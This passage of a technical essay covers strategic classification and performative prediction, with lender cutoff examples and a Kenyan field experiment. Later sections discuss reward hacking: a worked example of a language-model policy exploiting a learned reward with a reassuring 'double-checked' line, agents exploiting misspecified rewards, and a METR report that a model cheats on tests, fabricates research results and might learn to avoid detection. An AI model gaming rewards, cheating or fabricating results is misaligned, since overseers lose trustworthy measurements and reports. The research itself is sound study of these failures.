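Ahmadi and colleagues repair the perceptron by replacing some observed points with substitutes that allow for possible manipulation, and by requiring a positive score for acceptance. The repaired version makes a bounded number of mistakes if some linear classifier separates the original points with a margin. They also extend the method to cases where the learner must estimate how far people can move. Another standard method, the Halving algorithm, predicts by majority vote among the rules that have made no mistakes so far. The survey *Incentive-Aware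 Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) reports that it can also make infinitely many mistakes against strategic applicants.

Chen and colleagues use a limit on movement to infer some of the missing information. If a sender can move a message by at most δ, the version written for any other classifier lies within 2δ of the observed one. If that classifier's boundary is more than 2δ from the observed message, both versions fall on the same side of it, which reveals whether that classifier would have been right. Their algorithm, Grinder, combines these inferences with random exploration, and its regret grows roughly like √T in favourable cases. However, it has to compute the volumes of high-dimensional regions, which is intractable in general, and Hutton and colleagues note that its regret bound can grow in proportion to T on some sequences.

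Hutton and colleagues assume that the learner knows exactly which changes each applicant could make. Occasionally, their method uses a rule that accepts everyone. The applicant in that round has no reason to change anything, so the learner sees their true features and can work out how each candidate rule would have treated them. If one of the candidate rules is perfect, the learner discards every rule that would have misclassified that applicant. In other rounds, it picks a surviving rule at random and reveals it before the applicant responds. With 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 applicants, the learner would use the accept-everyone rule in about 2.6% of rounds and make on the order of 260 mistakes, ignoring constants.

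When no rule is perfect, a learner can achieve a Stackelberg regret of order √(T log n) over T rounds with n candidate rules, which is the best possible rate even when applicants are honest. The best earlier bound with a similarly mild dependence on n grew like T^(3/4). But the learner must sometimes use a rule outside its candidate set, such as accepting everyone, which could be expensive for a lender. If the learner doesn't know which changes applicants can make, earlier work shows that the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to n instead of log n.

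## Strategic classification: how individual best responses shape the data

The results so far take the distribution map as given. Research on strategic classification derives it from individual choices. A person with features x changes them to the x′ that maximizes

$$b\,f(x')-c(x,x')$$

where b is what acceptance is worth and, as in the definition of social burden, f(x′) is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and c(x, x′) is the cost of the change. This is a best response like that of the simulated loan applicants of Perdomo and colleagues, except that they gained from every small change in their score, and here only acceptance counts.

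### A lender with a cutoff

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, ten at each whole-number score from 1 to 100. Those who score at least 50 would repay a loan, and the others would not. A loan is worth $200 to an applicant. Raising a score by one point costs the applicant $20 and doesn't affect whether they repay.

An applicant with score x below the cutoff t moves up to t if 20(t − x) is less than 200, which means a gap of at most nine points. Nobody goes past t, because further points cost money and gain nothing. If the cutoff is 50, everyone with a score from 41 to 49 moves to 50. The new data then have no applicants from 41 to 49 and 100 at 50, of whom 90 would default.

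Like the earlier bank with its bar of 6, a lender that expects this can avoid all errors by raising its cutoff to 59, which only people who started at 50 or above can reach. In general, if a point costs c, the lender should add about b/c to the cutoff it would use for people who don't respond.

Refitting performs worse. Suppose the lender learns whether each applicant would have repaid and changes the cutoff only if a different cutoff would have made fewer errors on the latest data.

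| Cutoff | At the cutoff, would default | At the cutoff, would repay | Next cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90 | 10 | 51 |
| 51 | 80 | 20 | 52 |
| 52 | 70 | 30 | 53 |
| 53 | 60 | 40 | 54 |
| 54 | 50 | 50 | 54 |

The cutoff rises one point at a time and stops at 54, where rejecting all the applicants bunched at that score would turn away as many good borrowers as bad ones. The lender still makes 50 bad loans each round.

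### Many features and one price

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes the general problem as a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier, and a Contestant, who sees it and can change their features in response. The Contestant receives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so they will change their features to gain acceptance if doing so reduces their payoff by less than 2. The Jury wants its decisions to match the correct labels for people's original features. The strategic maximum is the best accuracy that any published classifier can achieve.

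Their main result is for separable costs, which have the form

$$c(x,y)=\max\{0,\;c_2(y)-c_1(x)\}$$

In one example, a school admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success at school. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and going back costs nothing. More generally, each set of features has a price, and the cost of moving from one set to another is the increase in price, or zero if the price falls.

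With such costs, a problem with many features reduces to choosing a single cost cutoff. For any classifier, everyone who can reach the lowest-cost set of features it accepts will get in, so the Jury loses nothing by also accepting every set that costs more. The Jury chooses the cutoff by testing candidates on labelled examples and counting the errors each would make once people had gamed it at a cost of up to 2 units.

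According to the bound that Hardt and colleagues prove, about 400,000 examples are enough to come within ten percentage points of the strategic maximum with 95% confidence. This number doesn't depend on the number of features or how complicated the true rule is. But the strategic maximum can itself be low. For example, if every family can afford an attic full of books, no rule based on books can tell the pupils apart.

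*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticizes the assumption of separable costs as unrealistic, because it makes moving between any two sets of features free in at least one direction. For example, either an applicant with large savings and many debts could switch to small savings and no debts at no cost, or the reverse switch would be free. Hardt and colleagues extend their method to costs that are the minimum of several separable costs, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of separable costs. Finding the optimum for general costs is NP-hard, even when every change costs either 1.5, which people will accept, or 2.5, which they won't.

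"Strategic Classification" tested its method on 7,076 "tips", short user posts about places, from a Brazilian social network called Apontador. Half were spam. The experiment used 15 of the 60 available features and assigned a rough cost to changing each one. Increasing the number of followers by one standard deviation costs a spammer ten times as much as increasing the number of words by one standard deviation, and removing a web address costs revenue because the message may no longer serve its purpose.

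Hardt and colleagues compared their method with a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. They deliberately gave their method the wrong costs. The true costs included a term that isn't separable, and in one test the assumed cost vector pointed about 23 degrees away from the true one. Their classifier was still more accurate once there was even a small amount of gaming. A hybrid of the two classifiers often gave a better trade-off between accuracy and resistance to gaming. However, the researchers didn't observe real spammers responding to either classifier, but calculated the responses from cost values that they call rather arbitrary.

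### Gaming and improvement

Buying books without reading them is gaming, because it changes the feature but not the outcome. In Indonesia, adding a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, but hiding a television doesn't make a household poorer. Improvement changes both the feature and the outcome. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, give the example of an exam that leads students to study and learn.

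Suppose the lender's applicants raise their scores by paying off debts, and anyone who reaches 50 becomes able to repay. With a cutoff of 50, the 90 applicants who raise their scores to the cutoff become good borrowers. The lender accepts 600 people, all of whom repay, and the next refit leaves the cutoff at 50.

The cutoff of 59, which was right when applicants were gaming, is now a poor choice. Applicants who started between 50 and 58 spend money to prove they are qualified when they already were, and those who started between 41 and 49 don't try to reach the cutoff. The lender accepts only 510 people. It still makes no errors, so a lender that looks only at its error rate has no reason to prefer one cutoff to the other.

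Improvement changes how many people have each score, but people with a given score still repay as often as before, so the old model remains correct. Gaming changes how often people with a given score repay, by an amount that depends on the cutoff. A refit matches the repayment rates under the last cutoff, but deploying the new cutoff changes those rates again.

The lender can tell which case it faces only from data collected after deployment. Before deployment, exactly those applicants with a score of 50 or more would have repaid in both cases. In the first data collected afterwards, 90% of the applicants at the cutoff would default in the gaming case and none would in the improvement case.

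Gaming can even help a lender if people who would repay find it easier than others do. A high cutoff would identify these people if they were the only ones able to raise their scores. Björkegren and colleagues compare this to the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, in which an action that takes effort or money reveals something about the people who take it.

### Gaps, piles and people who don't respond

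The gap below the cutoff and the pile on it also occur outside the lender example. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that when a population spread continuously over its features faces a hard accept-or-reject rule, and everyone knows the rule and responds perfectly, the resulting distribution is either unchanged or discontinuous. The discontinuity remains even if some people find it harder than others to change their features, because this affects who moves but not where they move to. People who respond only approximately may overshoot the cutoff, but nobody makes the effort to land just short of it, so a gap remains.

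Jagadeesan and colleagues look for such breaks in three sets of data:

- In a 2003 dataset of US credit scores, which run from 300 to 850, lenders commonly required 620 for a loan at the prime rate. The distribution of scores looks continuous.
- Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, and some restaurants post fake reviews of themselves. A 2012 study by Michael Anderson and Jeremy Magruder found no significant jump in the number of restaurants at the rounding thresholds.
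- Scores on New York high school exit exams did jump at the cutoffs, because teachers nudged pupils over them while grading. After the state reformed grading in 2012, the jumps disappeared.

The exams show that the predicted pile appears when people know the rule and control the score exactly, as the teachers did. The credit scores are weaker evidence against the standard model because, as Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge, lenders use other information and different cutoffs. The distribution would also be smooth if hardly anyone gamed the score, which is consistent with the model if gaming is too expensive.

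Their second result concerns populations in which some people never respond. In the lender example, suppose one applicant in ten at each score never responds, and gaming again has no effect on repayment. With a cutoff of 59, the lender's only errors are rejecting the nine good borrowers who stayed between 50 and 58. This is still the best cutoff. But in the data it produces, those nine are the only people between 50 and 58, so a cutoff of 50 would make no errors on that data. The lender therefore lowers the cutoff to 50, and 81 bad borrowers move up to it.

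Further refits raise the cutoff to 51, 52, 53 and 54. At 54, only four people remain between 50 and 53, all of them good borrowers, so the lender lowers the cutoff back to 50 to accept them. The cycle then repeats. If half the applicants never respond, the cutoff climbs only to 53 before it falls back.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove this for continuous scores, where the chance of a good outcome rises with the score. A stable cutoff exists if everyone responds or if nobody does. If some people respond and others never do, whatever the proportions, no cutoff is stable, even under a weaker definition that requires only that small changes to the cutoff don't reduce the error. Refitting then makes the cutoff swing between the one that suits the original population and a higher one. In a simulation with 100,000 people, the swings were substantial even when almost everyone responded.

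The cause is the loss rather than how far the data move. When the lender raises the cutoff from 50 to 51 in the original example, where everyone responds, the data move by only 0.18 in earth mover's distance. But the contraction theorem also requires a strongly convex and smooth loss, and the number of wrong decisions is neither. Jagadeesan and colleagues show with their own example that limiting how far the data move does not guarantee a stable classifier when the loss counts errors.

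### Noisy responses

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose replacing the standard model with noisy response, in which each person responds perfectly to a slightly wrong version of the rule. Suppose the cutoff is 50, and each applicant with a score of 45 acts on a perceived cutoff drawn uniformly from between 45 and 55. Half of these applicants aim too low and fail, while the rest aim higher than necessary and succeed. Somebody with a score of 52 may raise it to 54 even though they already pass. As a result, the pile of scores at the cutoff spreads out and the gap just below it partly fills in.

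If the noise makes the data vary smoothly with the rule, a locally stable classifier exists, meaning one where no small change would improve its fit to the data it induces. With a single cutoff, this follows from the continuity argument used earlier for one-parameter models, applied to how much a slightly higher or lower cutoff would improve the fit to the latest data. The data still vary smoothly when some people never respond, so a locally stable classifier still exists. The theorem does not guarantee that refitting reaches it.

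If people respond in this way, a lender that measures the amount of noise and the cost of changing features can work out the best cutoff without first deploying a bad one.

Secrecy is one possible source of noise. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies people who don't know the classifier and have to estimate it from examples. Jagadeesan and colleagues argue that people respond imperfectly even to a published rule, citing a field experiment in Kenya.

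### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, ran that experiment to test rules that account for gaming in advance. They doubt that retraining is enough because of a simulation with 10,000 people, in which an ordinary regression puts a weight of 3 on one behaviour. Half the people can change that behaviour ten times more easily than the rest, so they shift it by 30 units while the rest shift it by 3. Differences in the behaviour then mostly reflect how easily people can game the rule.

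The next refit drops that behaviour and relies on two others, which people then exploit. The refitted rule has a squared error of 1.9 on the data used to fit it and 1,491 after deployment. After a thousand refits, the error after deployment still alternates between about 1,100 and 8,400. A rule that anticipates the responses, and is given the true distribution of costs, has an error of about 7. Björkegren and colleagues chose the numbers to make gaming matter.

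In practice a lender has to estimate the costs. In Kenya, 27% of adults at the time had a small loan from a phone app that scores borrowers on how they use their phones. Bloomberg reported that one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm and then took $30,000 in a day.

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their own app paid people according to predicted traits such as income or intelligence. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, and the app recorded over a thousand features of their phone use. In some weeks participants had no reason to change their behaviour, while in others the app paid them for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers used these payments to measure how easily people could change each behaviour. One cent of reward raised the number of texts by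 49 times as much as it raised the number of people called during working hours.

In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if their phone use made them look like, for example, a high earner. The researchers randomly assigned each offer to an ordinary rule or a strategy-robust one. They also randomized whether participants saw the formula, along with a calculator for trying out different behaviour.

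The model of behaviour is the same as for the simulated lender, with a payment linear in the features and a quadratic cost. Each behaviour therefore shifts by its weight in the formula divided by its cost coefficient. The ordinary income rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. With an estimated cost coefficient of 0.035, a typical participant would respond by sending about 11 fewer texts a week. The strategy-robust rule deducted 0.107 cents per text, which would lead to about three fewer texts a week.

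The table gives the typical error in the payments, in dollars, over all the traits.

| | Ordinary rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to change behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Rule in use, formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Rule in use, formula shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Showing the formula raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. The strategy-robust rule's error with its formula shown was 9.3% higher than the ordinary rule's with its formula hidden. For the income rule alone, the strategy-robust version's advantage with the formula shown was only 19 cents, about the size of the standard errors.

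Participants gamed the ordinary rule less effectively than the model predicted. When they could see the formula, the rule's error was $4.64, while the model had predicted $7.78. In that condition, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, whereas 61% went against it when the formula was hidden. Most of these estimates are not statistically significant, but they fit a noisy response better than a perfect one.

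The experiment provides less evidence about cutoffs or refitting. Payments rose gradually with the prediction, so people had no cutoff to reach, and the researchers did not retrain the ordinary rule on the behaviour it had produced. Phone use also explained only about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence, so neither rule could lose much accuracy.

A lender that can't afford such an experiment could ask people how they would respond. In their online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report that the cost of changing the number of texts sent, as estimated from survey answers, was about 110 times the measured value. Even so, their model predicts that an income rule based on the survey would achieve about four-fifths of the improvement available from measured costs. It predicts no improvement from a survey-based rule for intelligence. The same model overestimated how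 well people would game the ordinary rule.

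## Whether more capable optimizers break the sensitivity bound

Participants in the Kenyan experiment gamed the ordinary rule less effectively than a model of perfect responders predicted. More capable responders would probably come closer to that prediction. This bears on premise 4 of the reply to Goodhart's law, because repeated refitting is guaranteed to converge only if the sensitivity ε is below γ/β. The argument that capability breaks this bound has four steps:

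1. A more capable responder can change its data more cheaply or choose its changes more accurately.
2. Either ability makes the data more sensitive to the model.
3. The ratio γ/β depends on the learner's loss, so it does not rise to compensate.
4. Once ε exceeds γ/β, the learner can no longer count on refitting to converge.

### Cheaper changes

In the simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, loan applicants have a linear gain and a quadratic cost, so they move their features by εθ, where ε is inversely proportional to the cost of a change. If the cost of every change is divided by k, the features move by kεθ, and both the sensitivity and the contraction ratio ρ are multiplied by k. Dividing the cost by three would raise ε from 0.01, the only simulated value that the theorem covered, to 0.03, which is above the limit.

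*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) also notes that ε grows when features are easier to manipulate. It adds that for a traffic app, ε is roughly proportional to the number of users, because more drivers react to each forecast. When a developer trains a language model against a learned score, that model produces all the new data, as if every driver used the app.

The third step holds exactly for squared loss. For logistic loss, γ/β can even fall, because β depends on the size of the features, which responders can increase. Under Perdomo and colleagues' formula, β rises from about 2.6 to 6.6 when applicants move four standard deviations from their original position. The learner can increase γ by penalizing large weights, but we saw earlier that a heavy penalty can remove the accurate model from the set of stable ones.

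Responders can break the bound without being very capable. Farina and Perdomo call the assumption of weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice", citing studies of medicine, education and online search. A doctor who treats every patient above a certain predicted risk causes the same kind of jump as the school district's cutoff, without trying to game the model.

### A policy with a trick

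A responder with better information and finer search gets closer to its exact best response, which can jump when the rule changes slightly. A made-up example shows how this affects refitting.

Suppose a developer trains a language model, the policy, using scores from a reward model fitted to human judgements. The policy can add a trick to any answer, such as a line saying it has double-checked the work, and before training it does so half the time. The reward model gives the trick a weight w. Human raters find the line reassuring when it is rare and annoying when it is common. They give the line an average mark of 1 − 2p, where p is the share of answers that contain it.

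Training raises the score but penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. The temperature τ is the weight of this penalty, so a lower τ means harder optimization. The policy's best p maximizes

$$w\,p-\tau\left[p\ln\frac{p}{1/2}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1/2}\right]$$

where the bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy. Setting the slope to zero gives w = τ ln(p/(1 − p)), or p = σ(w/τ), where σ is the logistic function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The developer then collects new marks and sets w to their average:

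$$w_{t+1}=1-2\,\sigma(w_t/\tau)$$

Starting from a weight of 1, two temperatures lead to these sequences:

| τ | Successive weights | Share of answers with the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.46, 0.23, −0.11, 0.06 | 73%, 39%, 56%, 47%, 51% |
| 0.25 | 1, −0.96, 0.96, −0.96, 0.96 | 98%, 2%, 98%, 2%, 98% |

The weight w = 0 is stable at every temperature, and the refit has slope −1/(2τ) there. With a loss of (y − w)²/2, where y is the mark, β and γ are both 1. If every rater's mark shifts by the same amount, ε and ρ are both 1/(2τ). Refitting therefore converges when τ is above ½. At τ = 0.25, each refit overcorrects, and the policy alternates between using the trick almost always and almost never.

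The formula σ(w/τ) also describes a policy with no penalty whose estimate of w has a random error drawn from a logistic distribution with scale τ. More accurate search then has the same effect as a weaker penalty. As τ approaches zero, the policy uses the trick in every answer when w is positive and in none when w is negative, and the refits alternate between −1 and 1.

The argument from capability does not hold in every case, as two variations show. In the first, the policy optimizes exactly, with no penalty, but the trick's usefulness varies from prompt to prompt. For each prompt, the score adds a bonus or deduction drawn uniformly from between −a and a. The policy uses the trick where w plus this amount is positive, which is a share ½ + w/(2a) of prompts, and refitting changes w to −w/a. With a = 2, refitting converges as it did at τ = 1. An exact optimizer can therefore respond smoothly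 if the trick's usefulness varies enough across prompts, but not if the trick is equally useful on all of them.

In the second variation, raters come to like what they often see, so the average mark is 2p − 1. At τ = 0.25, ρ is again 2, but refitting now converges. Starting from 0.1, the weight climbs through 0.20, 0.38 and 0.64 and settles at 0.96, where the policy uses the trick in 98% of answers. At τ = 1, the weight would have returned to 0. In this variation, greater capability removes the guarantee of convergence, but refitting still converges.

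### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

The penalty limits the sensitivity of any policy that the developer trains with it, however capable the policy is. In the example, the share p changes by p(1 − p)/τ per unit of w, which is never more than 1/(4τ), even for an exact optimizer. A similar limit, proportional to 1/τ, holds when the score is a weighted sum of many features, provided that those features vary within fixed bounds. This argument doesn't cover loan applicants, whose costs the lender doesn't set.

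The penalty is especially effective against rare tricks. If the starting policy used a trick in one answer in a million, a weight of 1 at τ = 1 would raise that rate to less than three in a million.

But the developer has to keep τ high. At τ = 0.05, the best policy under the penalty would use the same rare trick in 99.8% of answers. The policy can reach that rate only if training finds the trick, so capability matters again even though the limit on sensitivity has not changed. A high τ also holds back real improvements, exactly as it holds back the trick. An improvement with a weight of 1 that starts in half of all answers would reach 98% of them at τ = 0.25 but only 73% at τ = 1.

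*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* used a penalty weight of 0.0001. If scores differ by about 1, the corresponding limit on ε in the trick example is 5,000, which is far too high to guarantee anything. Training length, at 6,000 steps per round, probably restrained the policy more than the penalty did. According to an appendix, the map from reward model to policy is generally not ε-sensitive. This is compatible with the 1/τ limit because training does not find the exact optimum, and a small change in a network's parameters can change its scores a lot.

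In some of the paper's runs, the starting point also changes. Each round of training begins from a policy partly or wholly carried over from the previous round, and the penalty applies to the distance from that policy. If each round started from the last policy and raters kept giving the rare trick a mark of 1, then at τ = 1 its odds would rise by a factor of 2.7 per round. After 14 rounds the policy would use the trick in more than half of its answers, even though the penalty limited the change in each round.

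### Small changes in predictions

Sensitivity that is large when measured in parameters may be small when measured in predictions, as in the theorem of Mofakhami and colleagues, but a capable optimizer can make it large by that measure too. The theorem averages differences in prediction over the original population, which contains hardly any of the outputs that a capable optimizer looks for. Suppose two reward models agree on everything except a trick found in one original answer in a million, where their scores differ by 1. Their root-mean-square difference is 0.001, so they count as nearly identical. If a policy trained against one uses the trick in one answer in a million, and a policy trained against the other uses it in every answer, the χ² divergence between the two sets of answers is about a million. Dividing by the squared distance gives a sensitivity of at least about 10¹².

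Comparing reward models by their predictions rather than their parameters therefore helps if the models agree in every region the policy might reach. A weak policy may stay close to the original data, but a stronger one can reach regions where almost no data constrain the score. There, comparing predictions makes the problem look worse than comparing parameters might.

### Smoothing and mixtures

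The developer can also remove the cycle by refitting more gradually. At τ = 0.25, moving w only halfway to each new fit gives weights of 1, 0.018, −0.009 and 0.005. Near w = 0, the weights converge if each step covers less than 4τ/(1 + 2τ) of the gap to the new fit. This limit falls as the policy becomes more capable, from two-thirds at τ = 0.25 to about 4% at τ = 0.01.

Gradual refitting also undermines premise 1, which requires each refit to make the proxy accurate where the optimizer now is. A refit that covers 4% of the gap leaves 96% of the error for the policy to exploit until the next refit. When raters like what is familiar, smaller steps delay the rise to 98% use but don't prevent it.

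For more general problems, the worst-case limit of (ρ/2)ᵗ that Khorsandi and colleagues proved for mixing data from earlier rounds still applies if the learner also penalizes each model for moving away from the last one. There are therefore problems with ρ of 2 or more on which none of these methods converges. The convergence rates they prove for refitting with only the penalty are no better than those for ordinary refitting. Smoothing may therefore allow convergence at somewhat higher sensitivity, but a responder who can change several times more easily can push sensitivity past the new limit.

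No-regret algorithms produce a stable mixture of models however strongly people respond, so this reply needs no limit on sensitivity. It is also the only reply that a jump in the response does not weaken, but it aims for a weaker goal than a single accurate model. Suppose τ is almost zero and the mixture consists of weights just above and just below zero, in equal shares. The policy uses the trick in every answer when the weight is above zero and in none when it is below. The marks are −1 and 1, so no fixed weight has a lower average loss than weights near zero, and the mixture is stable. Yet each reward model is wrong about the trick by a whole mark while that model is in use, so the correction described in premise 1 never happens.

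Farina and Perdomo also show that a developer can stop randomizing when ρ is at most 1, because averaging the models in a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture then gives a single stable model. They give no such guarantee for ρ above 1, so the developer may have to keep randomizing if the responder is capable enough. The algorithms with proven guarantees also mostly assume a convex loss, but a neural reward model's loss is not convex in its parameters.

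### Evidence on capability and exploitation

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt studied how agents' capability affects their exploitation of flawed rewards. They trained agents in four simulated settings and varied network size, training length, and how finely the agents could act and observe. More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy reward and lower on the true goal, and sometimes the change was abrupt.

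In one setting, an agent controls a car joining a motorway, and the proxy is the average speed of traffic. Agents with smaller networks merged, but those with larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road, because merging slows the more numerous cars already on the motorway. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, the measure the designers cared about. These experiments held the proxy fixed and varied the agent, whereas ε measures how much a given agent's behaviour changes when the proxy does. They support the idea that capable agents find exploits suddenly, but they do not directly support the claim that such agents are more sensitive to changes in the proxy.

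Gao, Schulman and Hilton, also in 2022, found a different pattern with learned scores for language models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* reports their finding that policy size did not affect the shape of the overoptimization curve, and uses it to justify experiments with a 410-million-parameter policy. But size is only one part of capability, and the two 2022 studies used very different tasks. The evidence that refitting makes reward models more robust comes from that small policy, which is much weaker than current ones.

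More recently, in June 2026, the AI evaluation organization METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed and approved the report. According to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026), OpenAI also acknowledges in the model's documentation that the model sometimes cheats on tasks and fabricates research results.

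The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Buntz reports that this length was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update published that November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

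The result does not show that cheating rises steadily with capability. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models on software and research work, so its higher cheating rate may have more to do with how OpenAI trained it. METR also believes that a test's prompt wording can affect the rate. A lower rate would not necessarily be reassuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* quotes METR's warning that if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, it would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

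A developer also can't infer much about sensitivity from a cheating rate. At a weight of zero, the policy in the trick example uses the trick in half of its answers at any temperature, but ε is four times as large at τ = 0.25 as at τ = 1. To estimate ε, a developer would have to train the same policy against two slightly different reward models and compare the outputs. This would give only a lower bound, because ε is the largest response over all pairs of reward models.

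There appears to be no published measurement of ε for a language model trained against a learned score. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) calls direct measurement challenging and proposes a substitute, which compares a reference model's prediction errors on the data that two deployed models induce. The substitute is easier to calculate but depends on the choice of reference model. In the trick example at τ = 0.25, the average marks alternate between −0.96 and 0.96. A reference model that always predicts a mark of zero has the same squared error, about 0.92, on both sets of marks. The comparison would therefore show no change in the data, even though the policy has gone from using the trick in 98% of its answers to 2%.

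## Responders that remember, improve or look ahead

Measuring sensitivity makes sense only if deploying the same model twice would produce the same data, and the convergence theorem assumes this too. The assumption fails when loan applicants still follow last year's advice, when spammers get better over time, or when drivers know that their actions will change a price.

### Data that depend on yesterday's data

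Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, which gives today's distribution from yesterday's distribution and today's model:

$$d_t=\mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t)$$

The sensitivity ε now limits both influences. Today's data move by at most ε for each unit by which yesterday's data differ, plus ε for each unit by which the model differs. If ε is below 1 and the learner leaves a model in place, the data settle at a distribution that depends only on that model. The equilibrium is a stable pair, which consists of a model and the distribution it settles at, with the model being the best fit to that distribution. Brown and colleagues prove that repeated risk minimization converges to a unique stable pair if

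$$\varepsilon\Big(1+\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\Big)<1$$

When β = γ, this requires ε to be below ½, whereas the theorem without memory allows anything below 1.

The market forecast shows why the limit is lower. Suppose some visitors come out of habit, so that attendance is 1 plus 0.6 times last week's attendance plus 0.6 times the forecast. If the site publishes last week's attendance as its forecast, attendance starting at 0 goes to 1, 2.2 and 3.64, and grows without bound. Yet raising the forecast by one unit raises that week's attendance by only 0.6. If the site held its forecast at θ, attendance would settle at 2.5 + 1.5θ, so each extra unit of forecast would eventually raise attendance by 1.5.

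In general, the eventual sensitivity is at most ε/(1 − ε), and the condition above is equivalent to ε/(1 − ε) < γ/β. A lender that changes its model for a month and measures the response could therefore find a sensitivity below γ/β and still have a loop that diverges. If the optimal model is the one with the lowest loss after the data have settled, ε/(1 − ε) also replaces ε in the bound on the distance between stable and optimal models.

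### Inertia and delay

A slow response can also help. In one of the cases that Brown and colleagues describe, a share δ of the population adjusts to the current model each round and the rest stay as they were:

$$d_t=(1-\delta)\,d_{t-1}+\delta\,D(\theta_t)$$

In the market, this has the same effect as moving the site only a fraction δ of the way to each new fit. Inertia therefore slows convergence at a slope of 0.5 but makes refitting converge at a slope of −1.2 when δ = 0.5. In the second case the joint sensitivity is 0.6, as it was in the market with habitual visitors. The theorem covers neither market, although this one converges and the one with habitual visitors diverges.

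Inertia is different from delay. Suppose the site itself moves halfway to each new fit and the slope is −2.5. If people respond to the current forecast, the forecasts settle at 0.29. If they respond to last week's forecast, the sequence is 0, 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.25, −0.31, 0.03 and 0.91. The swings keep growing because the site raises its forecast again before people have reacted to the previous rise.

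People may also learn about a model at different speeds. Brown and colleagues consider k groups of equal size, where the first responds to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on. Refitting still converges if ρ is below 1, but more slowly. In the market with a slope of 0.9 and three groups, cutting the error a thousandfold takes about 132 weekly refits. A site that waits three weeks between refits, so that everyone has caught up, needs only 66 refits, but these take 198 weeks.

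A simulation with the Kaggle credit data and three groups showed the same trade-off at sensitivities of 1 and 25. At both settings, accuracy was high long before the weights stopped moving. Applicants in the best-informed group did better at first. Over the first ten rounds at a sensitivity of 25, they received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest group, or 2.09% more if the lender waited between refits.

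In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Brown and colleagues found that large sensitivities led to periodic swings, both with three slow groups and when 70% of the population adjusted each round. They report no such swings in the corresponding simulation without memory. They also warn that an institution has no clear way to check whether a fixed transition map exists, let alone how sensitive it is.

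Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the version of the problem with memory is a Markov decision process, the standard framework in reinforcement learning. The state is the current distribution, and each action is a model to deploy. They still expect specialized methods to be more efficient than reinforcement learning, because the learner can also use each round's sample to learn something about models it did not deploy.

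### Any history at all

Farina and Perdomo drop the transition map and let each round's data depend in any way on all the models deployed so far. They show that a no-regret algorithm still produces a performatively stable sequence, meaning that no single model would have had a noticeably lower loss, averaged over all rounds, on the data that arose. The proof is the same as for stable mixtures, except that the distribution in round t replaces D(θₜ).

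The guarantee is weaker when the population has memory. Without memory, a learner can keep drawing models from a stable mixture and expect the same data on average. When the order of deployment matters, redeploying the old models at random may produce quite different data. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a music service whose recommendations shape what people want to hear later. If the playlists gradually narrow listeners' tastes, a service that predicts those narrowed tastes well can have a stable sequence. The comparison used to judge stability leaves out what people would have come to like if they had heard something else. Policy regret includes this kind of loss.

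### A target that moves

A responder that keeps improving changes the map itself. Suppose attendance at the market is a(t) + sθ(t), where a(t) rises by c every week for reasons unrelated to the forecast. Refitting gives

$$\theta_{t+1}=a_t+s\,\theta_t$$

The stable forecast is a(t)/(1 − s), so it rises by c/(1 − s) a week. If |s| is below 1, the published forecast ends up rising at the same rate. Each forecast equals the attendance of the week before, so the site's error is one week's rise:

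$$y_t-\theta_t\;\to\;\frac{c}{1-s}$$

With c = 0.1, the error settles at 0.2 when s is 0.5 and at 1 when s is 0.9. The forecast trails the stable one by a larger amount, c/(1 − s)², which is 0.4 in the first case and 10 in the second. If a site's readers avoid crowds, the error is smaller, settling at 0.067 when s is −0.5.

Under a steady drift, the gap between the refitted forecast and the stable one stays constant. If the drift accelerates, the gap grows. When a(t) grows by 10% a week and s = 0.5, the forecast stays one-sixth below the stable one, so the gap also grows by 10% a week. Refitting twice as often roughly halves the drift between refits, if people respond quickly enough, but leaves fewer records for each fit.

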